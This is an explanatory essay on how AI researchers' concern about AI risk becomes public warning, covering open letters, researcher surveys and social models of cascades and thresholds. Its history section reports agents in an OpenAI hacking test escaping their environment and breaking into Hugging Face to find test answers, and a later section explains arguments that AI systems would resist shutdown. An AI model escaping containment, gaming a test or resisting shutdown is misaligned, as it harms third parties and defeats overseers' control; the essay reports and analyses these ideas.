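# Expert and Public Alarm About AI: How Concern Becomes a Public Stance

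## From private worry to public warning: the people, the words and a short history

Alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) is concern that people express in public so that others will pay attention or act. For decades it came mostly from scientists, writers and campaigners. In the summer and autumn of 2026, large numbers of employees and some chief executives of frontier companies joined in. These companies build the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of the alarm takes the form of open letters, which are public texts with a list of signatories, addressed to a government, an industry or everyone.

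One can trace how warnings about AI arise and spread without first settling how dangerous AI is, because sound and mistaken warnings can pass through the same colleagues, letters and newspapers.

### Concern, stance and ask

People who argue about AI warnings often fail to distinguish between believing that AI is dangerous, saying so, and wanting a particular response. Private concern is what a person believes about the dangers of AI, whether or not they voice it. A public stance is a position on AI risk that a person has taken publicly under their own name. The ask is the action requested in a letter or by a speaker, as distinct from the description of the danger.

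Imagine a researcher, Ines, who trains language models at a frontier company. She puts the chance that people lose control of advanced AI within twenty years at one in ten, but she has told only her husband, so her concern is not yet a public stance. A year later she takes a stance by repeating the figure in an interview under her own name, though she doesn't ask for any action. When a colleague sends her a letter demanding a six-month halt to training, she declines to sign because she thinks six months would change little and a less careful competitor would use the time. It would be wrong to infer from her refusal that she isn't worried, or from her interview that she supports the halt. People can also ask for action without sharing the concern. Someone who hardly thinks about extinction may sign a letter for stricter rules because they want the rules for other reasons.

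In May 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Two months earlier, campaigners had asked for a pause in AI training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense" at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks that worried him. In the same essay he called for a slowdown, three years after he had taken a public stance on extinction.

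People with different concerns can also make the same request. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted preparation for a slowdown and were not asking for one now. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed because he believed that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive.

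### Existential risk and immediate harms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss.

Many of the existential warnings draw on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good set out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Good wrote that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first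 ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The danger is that this proviso fails, and Good's reasoning doesn't establish how likely that is. A reader can accept every step and still expect improvement to be slow, because getting chips and electricity and running experiments all take time. A reader can also expect engineers to learn how to control each generation before they build the next. Much of the dispute over the size of the risk is about how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to control it.

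People who warn about AI also disagree about which danger deserves attention. Those who put extinction first argue that society can compensate a fraud victim or retrain a clerk but could not recover from extinction, so even a small probability of it matters a great deal and precautions have to come beforehand. Others put immediate harms first because there are already victims, the companies that harmed them can be identified, and legislators could act this year. They argue that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from those victims and makes the companies' products seem more impressive.

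The two camps clashed in March 2023 over the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter was meant to cover both kinds of danger. It listed machine-made propaganda and lost jobs alongside "loss of control of our civilization", and its first footnote cited both the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days, Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors published a reply. They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined "digital minds" when the harm came from what particular companies were already doing to workers, artists and the public. The letter's mention of present harms did not satisfy them because they disagreed with its account of who was responsible.

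Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence statement of May 2023, denied that anyone has to choose between addressing AI's immediate risks and addressing the threat to human existence. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he listed misuse and misinformation among the immediate risks and said that governments and industry must "also seriously confront" the existential threat. He is right in principle, since a legislature can pass laws on both. His critics worry about what happens in practice, because front-page space and officials' time are limited. Only evidence about readers and governments can settle that question.

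### Who speaks, and what it costs them

Academic researchers have the most freedom to speak out. A professor with tenure is unlikely to lose a job over a warning and may gain readers, grants and ministers' attention. But they risk their standing among colleagues who find talk of extinction unscientific. The organisers of the May 2023 statement evidently took this risk seriously. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a very short text would overcome this obstacle.

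Staff at frontier AI companies see more than professors do, but they also risk more by speaking out. They can lose their salary and shares, and perhaps be sued. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. *Pacing the Frontier*, in 2026, looked much safer to sign. Amodei signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day of publication. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous when a user called akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on its first day. An anonymous signature supports a request without creating a public stance. The anonymous share was nearly half in 2024 and under a quarter in 2026, which fits a fall in the risk of speaking. But thirteen people are too few for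 a trend, and the earlier group was criticising its own employers.

Chief executives are free to speak, but many listeners doubt them. A warning about AI also advertises its power, and new rules may burden small rivals more than the large firm that proposed them. Critics use the term regulatory capture for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. After Amodei's essay appeared in September 2026, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would show the call to slow down was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported the challenge and suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should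 Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Executives can also face consequences for speaking out. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which disappointed investors who had hoped for a very large share sale. Competitors can also use a warning against the people who give it. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed the staff letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". An executive with a product to sell may be sincere, but an outsider learns less about private concern from that executive's warning than from the same warning from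 someone who stands to gain nothing.

Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety work to raise the alarm. Famous signatories bring them attention and donors, but a failed prediction damages the credibility they will want for their next letter. Journalists attract readers with a dramatic warning but lose trust if they pass on hype, and they largely decide which warnings people outside the field hear about. Members of the public risk almost nothing by signing an online list. Their signatures matter in large numbers, as a hint to politicians that voters care.

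### From 1965 to the autumn of 2026

Good wrote for specialists about a machine that nobody could build. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worried about how people behaved around existing machines. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, even where computers could make them.

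The warnings reached a mass audience in 2014. In October Elon Musk told a symposium at MIT that AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" to humanity and suggested regulatory oversight (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking, answering a question about the software he used to communicate, said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

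Both men then signed the first letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter was mild and called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. In July the institute helped organise a second letter, against autonomous weapons. Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among its signatories in *Open letter on AI weapons*.

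Two statements followed in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. The pause letter of 22 March asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement of 30 May.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

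The companies themselves took public positions in 2026. On 4 June Anthropic became the first of them to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The staff letter followed on 28 July. On 12 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in protest, Amodei published his essay, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed it within nine hours. President Trump replied the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears of "things that won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

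One event that summer comes up in almost everything people said afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of hacking ability on models working as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. The agents left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share AI models and code. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

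The break-in did little damage, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe. He gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown; the other was how fast AI was now helping to build its successors. The break-in is also hard to classify as either an immediate harm or an existential risk, because a real company was attacked and the cause was a small instance of the loss of control that earlier warnings had treated as a future danger.

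A successful warning passes through several stages: belief, disclosure, collective statement, news coverage, audience, and consequences. The staff letter went through all of them in little more than a week. Worried employees had to tell one another about their concerns before they could sign anything together. The day after they published the letter, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, to readers who would never have visited the letter's own site. By 4 August, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) had cited both the letter and the escaped agents in support of mandatory rules for AI. Most private concern never gets that far, and outsiders can hardly measure it unless somebody asks the researchers directly.

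## What AI researchers believe when they are surveyed

More than half of the AI researchers who answered a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026). Sandle took the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. However, the result measures support for a proposal, which is different from private concern. Readers also can't tell from the percentage alone whom the pollsters approached or how many people didn't respond. These details matter a great deal in this field, where the share of AI researchers who seem worried about catastrophe can be 3% or 78% depending on the survey.

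People who study AI's risks for a living report some of the highest levels of concern. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a University of Queensland announcement from June, describes a study in which 272 experts on AI risk judged AI a severe threat to national security, the financial sector and the information technology sector. They also placed catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards usually treat as tolerable, MIT Sloan reported. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which panel members give their judgements in rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others think, which tends to produce agreement. The panel was also probably more worried than AI researchers in general, because people who think a danger is imaginary rarely make a career of studying it.

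### Interviews with people close to the work

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. The interviews were about the automation of AI research, the loop Good described in 1965. Twenty of the 25 named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

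The participants agreed more about the early steps of AI progress than about where it would lead. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models become very good at coding, then take over parts of research and eventually run whole projects alone. One company researcher compared what comes after that to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. Participants worried most often that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Almost all of them wanted companies to be more transparent, but they split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them. Many would therefore not have signed a letter demanding red lines, despite their concern.

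The interviews are better evidence of how worried researchers reason than of how many there are, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They looked for people who had published papers on self-improving AI or taken part in related workshops, and they found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations. Someone who agrees to spend an hour discussing one danger is also likely to rank it highly.

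The field's history may help explain why university researchers sounded more sceptical. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls that they became averse to speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name because earlier researchers had promised too much. They learned to value rigorous results over predictions, and the academic says they are still a bit more cautious today, although AI can already do so much that little speculation is needed. If that is right, some of them may still decline to forecast a catastrophe out of professional habit, even if they privately fear one.

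### Familiar with machine learning, unfamiliar with the argument

Severin Field, who led the interviews, had earlier tried to find out what separates worried researchers from unworried ones. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), he emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 replies. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

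That statement is easy to accept because it concerns what researchers ought to care about and leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. In the same questionnaire, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The two shares add up to more than 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a researcher can think the risks are exaggerated and still think colleagues should worry about them.

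Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

Much of the dispute between these views is about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to run a warehouse will both fail if somebody switches them off, so each has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed in a wish to survive. Each could also do more with extra computers and money. A researcher has to know this argument before rejecting it,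 perhaps on the grounds that a system may never plan that far ahead or that engineers could make it indifferent to being switched off.

A minority of Field's respondents knew about instrumental convergence, though his paper gives inconsistent figures. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. The detailed results show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which would leave 37% who knew at least a little.

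The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts, and Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining them. But people who are already worried may be more likely to seek out the literature. The sample may also exaggerate the link between familiarity and concern, because about 9% of respondents were safety researchers. Field had recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship, where they would have learned the terms and encountered the concerns.

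### Researchers' worries in their own words

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires from people who had written AI papers. They suspected that earlier surveys had suggested worries to respondents, so they included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named hype.

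Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal and 9% saw more risks. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that a large majority worried that the risks and benefits would be unequally distributed. The UCL team collected these answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Tech Brew pointed out that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

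*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK's article about the survey, answers "Our survey suggests not" in its headline. That claim is stronger than the data support. The survey question had room for only one main worry, so a researcher who thinks extinction is possible but misinformation is certain may well write "misinformation". The UCL team also put answers about alignment and control (whether AI will serve human interests and stay under human control) into a separate category, which had 4% of responses. Some of those respondents may have been thinking of extinction without using the word.

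Scientists who view AI favourably on balance can still be very concerned about it. O’Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of 2,352 scientists perceived both high risks and high benefits. In a 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought that good outcomes from machines as capable as people were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

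### A number for extinction

That 2023 survey is part of a series by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The often-quoted 5% chance of human extinction comes from the same series. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the first two rounds, in 2016 and 2022, put almost identical questions to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded so many questions that much of its data is not comparable with the rest. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the pool to six conferences and journals and collected 2,778 responses, up from 738 in 2022.

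One version of the question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It covers existential risk as a whole and sets no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, revisited the 1,321 answers researchers gave to this version in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

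The median is the answer in the middle when one lines up all the answers by size, while the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose that eleven researchers give these percentages:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, **5**, 5, 8, 8, 10, 10

The sixth of the eleven answers is 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers sum to 55, so the mean is 55 ÷ 11 = 5%. If the last two researchers then read something alarming and change their answers from 10% to 60% and 70%, the median stays at 5%. But the mean rises to 165 ÷ 11 = 15%, although nine of the eleven haven't changed their minds.

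Journalists can therefore correctly report that researchers put the risk at either 5% or 16%. The first figure is the median, which describes a typical researcher. The second is the mean, which also reflects how high the worried minority's estimates are and is fairer if every researcher's estimate should count equally in a single probability. Neither figure shows how much researchers disagree, and a person who asks a chatbot will see even less disagreement. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

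### Does the question suggest its own answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The UCL team made the related complaint that the question treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and leaves them no way to frame their concerns differently.

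Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also asked about extinction in four different ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. Respondents didn't quit in disgust either, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

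Grace's most striking evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people. Their median answer was also 5%. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the most worried researchers were more likely to take the survey and pushed up the result. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, and may even support him. If people who have barely considered the subject give the same figure as everyone else, 5% may be the number that seems polite to give when asked how likely something strange and terrible is. Grace herself discusses the possibility that respondents unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something far smaller.

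She calls the forecasts rough estimates and values them for refuting the common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The criticism weakens that claim less than it weakens the 5% figure. Respondents who found the idea absurd could answer 0%, and some did, but most respondents gave a higher number.

### The people who don't answer

Every one of these studies heard from only a small part of the people it approached.

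| Study | People approached | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field and colleagues | Researchers with work or contacts related to self-improving AI | 25 | 14% |
| Field | Mostly conference authors, with some students and safety fellows | 111 | 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online from 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |

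The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4% figure includes only the responses the team analysed.

A low response rate distorts a survey's results when the people who reply think differently from those who don't, as happens if opinion affects who takes part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents, which the UCL researchers did not do. It also sent many reminders and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

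Grace accepts that some people, like Dietterich, don't respond because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up a tenth of nonrespondents, though she thinks that unlikely. Even if they did, and all of them would have answered 0%, the median would still be 5%, provided that the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents. With 15% taking part, the objectors would be 8.5% of everyone approached (a tenth of the other 85%). Another 41.5% would have to come from the remaining 91.5% to make up the lower half of the whole group. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received (41.5 ÷ 91.5 ≈ 0.45), which is still 5% because so many researchers chose that answer.

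The calculation depends on what is assumed about the people who didn't respond, who were more than three quarters of everyone approached. AI Impacts could check whether response rates varied with details such as sex and place of study. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of it. But AI Impacts couldn't compare the opinions of people who responded with those of people who didn't.

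### Anonymous answers beside public statements

In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic openly put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Researchers had been giving similar figures anonymously for years. In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That question was broader because it included permanent loss of control. Although the Anthropic researcher's figure was ordinary, it was news that an employee of a frontier company had given it publicly.

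Jacob Coxon made a stronger claim when he resigned from Anthropic that month. According to Common Dreams, he said that many of his colleagues in the industry privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". We can't check his claim against the surveys, because none of them drew a random sample of staff at frontier companies, and AI Impacts didn't ask about extinction by 2030.

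AI Impacts promised its respondents anonymity, which probably made them more candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether a person who answered 20% later signed a letter or kept quiet. Outsiders can only compare respondents and signatories as groups, and the groups differ. The list of the 1,171 employees who eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't show how many colleagues read the letter and declined.

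The median probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023, while public warnings went from the mild letter of 2015 to the extinction statement of 2023. A rise in the typical researcher's concern can't easily explain the stronger warnings. The minority with very high estimates may have grown without moving the median, or people may have become more willing to say what they already believed.

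No such comparison exists yet for the surge of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that the circumstances behind the familiar estimates had changed dramatically in a year, as AI systems became more autonomous, better at hacking and more useful in AI research. The November survey suggests that many researchers now want a slower pace, but a majority in favour of slowing down and a 5% probability are different measures, so comparing them can't show how much opinion has changed.

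Belief doesn't always change behaviour. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions AI researchers who say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as before. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, starts from this difficulty. It recommends surveying researchers about when they would act on their concern and what is stopping them.

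## How public warning spreads among experts

A researcher who gives an alarming figure in an anonymous survey may have good reasons not to repeat it in an interview. Only some of those reasons weaken as more colleagues speak up. Social scientists have several models of how people who have kept quiet start to speak out, and the events of September 2026 are documented in enough detail to apply them.

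### What speaking costs

How much a public warning damages a person's reputation depends on who else has spoken. The first member of a department to talk about human extinction may look like a crank, while the twentieth joins a recognised group. Losing a job is just as harmful when others have spoken, but a company will hesitate to dismiss twenty researchers whom its rivals would quickly hire.

Much of the pay at a frontier company comes as equity, meaning shares or something close to them. Equity "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in instalments, so people who leave early give up whatever has not yet vested. People who stay have another reason to be tactful, since a frightening remark could lower the value of their shares.

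In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused, or who later broke the agreement, could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who voiced no criticism was content or bound to silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the agreements.

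Kokotajlo was one of thirteen signatories of the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff discuss those risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that failed, they wanted companies not to punish people who went public with confidential information about a danger. They said ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because these laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

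Five of the thirteen still worked at a frontier company, and four of those five withheld their names. Only two of the eight who had left withheld theirs. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with a current employer being a stronger reason for silence than a former one.

### Waiting for others to speak

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a group can stay silent or suddenly act for reasons that have little to do with its average opinion. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others they must see acting before they act too. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning applies equally well to a risky public statement.

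In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts without company. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to act, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have acted. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody else would join after seeing only one person act. An observer would report a mass movement in the first case and one eccentric in the second, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

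Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If S people are acting now, F(S) people will act at the next step, and the process stops when F(S) = S. In the original crowd, F(1) = 2, so a second person joins the first. After the change, F(1) = 1, so no one else joins.

Granovetter also considered a more natural spread of thresholds, in which those of 100 people follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) is just under 12.2, about six people end up acting. If it is just over 12.2, nearly everybody does, even though the average is the same, because there are now barely enough people with low thresholds to keep the chain going. A surge of warnings can therefore follow a very small change in who is willing to speak, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the whole profession has become much more worried.

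The economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation for why people have thresholds in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A person deciding what to say in public weighs the approval or punishment that will follow against the discomfort of hiding what they think. The punishment shrinks as more people say the same thing, and at some point the discomfort outweighs it. Until then, the person may engage in preference falsification, which means saying something other than what they believe because of social or professional pressure. Because people hear only each other's public statements, they underestimate how many others secretly agree with them. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them.

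The pressure can also reverse. Once warning about AI is the respectable thing to do, a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated may keep quiet or sign a letter to avoid conflict. On Kuran's account, therefore, what people say after a silence breaks is not necessarily more honest than what they said before.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested part of this account in Saudi Arabia for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). Most of the young married men in the study privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Learning only what their neighbours thought changed what some of these men did. AI researchers are a very different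 group, and nobody has run a similar experiment at a frontier company.

### Copying people who may know more

People who speak after others may also have changed their minds because of what they heard. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, one person after another copies earlier choices because these outweigh their own evidence. People in the model do this because they are trying to be right, not because they fear punishment or want to fit in.

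Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Several researchers examine it separately, and each one's private evidence points to the truth 70% of the time. They announce their verdicts one after another. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and anyone who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced follows their own private evidence.

Ana speaks first and can only report what her own evidence suggests. Ben speaks next and repeats Ana's verdict if his evidence agrees with it. If his evidence disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, listeners can work out what each of them found.

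Suppose both have said "dangerous" and Carla's evidence points to "safe". Her finding cancels Ben's, which leaves Ana's, so Carla should put the probability of danger at 70% and say "dangerous" too. She would have said the same if her evidence had pointed to danger, so David, who comes after her, learns nothing from her verdict. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in, which means the verdicts of a hundred researchers would reflect the evidence of only two.

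The risk of a mistaken cascade follows from the first two verdicts:

- Ana and Ben are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- They are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- They disagree with probability 0.42, in which case their evidence cancels and the next two people start afresh.

A cascade begins only when two such verdicts agree. Both are wrong with probability 0.09 and both are right with probability 0.49, so the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. This is better than the 30% error rate of a researcher working alone, but a cascade leaves nearly all of the group's evidence unused. If 100 researchers each reported their own evidence and took a vote, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

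Cascades are also fragile. Since everyone can work out that the agreement rests on very little information, one good piece of new public evidence may be enough to reverse it.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades with student volunteers in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The students each drew a ball from a hidden urn, privately noted its colour and took turns guessing aloud which of two urns the balls came from. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses gave someone a reason to ignore their own ball. But researchers who discuss AI can usually read one another's arguments and look at the same test results, and people are less likely to copy a view when they can check the reasons for it. A one-sentence statement or a repost is closer to the experiment than a technical paper is, because it gives readers little beyond the conclusion.

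### Knowing that others know

Suppose Ines, the researcher who had told only her husband about her fears, and eleven colleagues all want their company to slow a project down. Each is willing to tell the director, but only if the other eleven will too. A personnel officer who has spoken to all of them emails each one separately, in confidence, that all twelve are worried. Ines now knows that everyone shares her concern, but she doesn't know that the others received the same email. She assumes they still feel alone and will keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too.

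If the officer reads the same sentence aloud at a meeting, all twelve hear it and see one another hearing it. The sentence contains nothing that wasn't in the email, but they can now act because it has become common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies work this way. He also applied the idea to television advertising. When a product is worth having only if other people have it too, companies pay extra to advertise it during the most popular programmes, because viewers know that many others are watching.

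People in Granovetter's model act in sequence because they respond to what others have already done, while people in Chwe's model can act all at once because they respond to what they expect others to do next. This reasoning is familiar to people at frontier companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Staff at Google and OpenAI had given a similar reason for an earlier letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*.

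The models lead to different expectations about a run of warnings:

| Model | Who speaks early | What moves the next person | What a later voice adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | People with little to lose, or who find silence hardest to bear | Enough others have spoken | Evidence of what that person already believed, unless pressure made them join |
| Information cascade | Whoever happens to come first, or whoever seems best informed | Earlier speakers probably know something | Nothing, once the copying has started |
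| Common knowledge | Someone whom everybody can see everybody else listening to | The others now know it too, and may act | Reassurance that others will act, but little about the danger |

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

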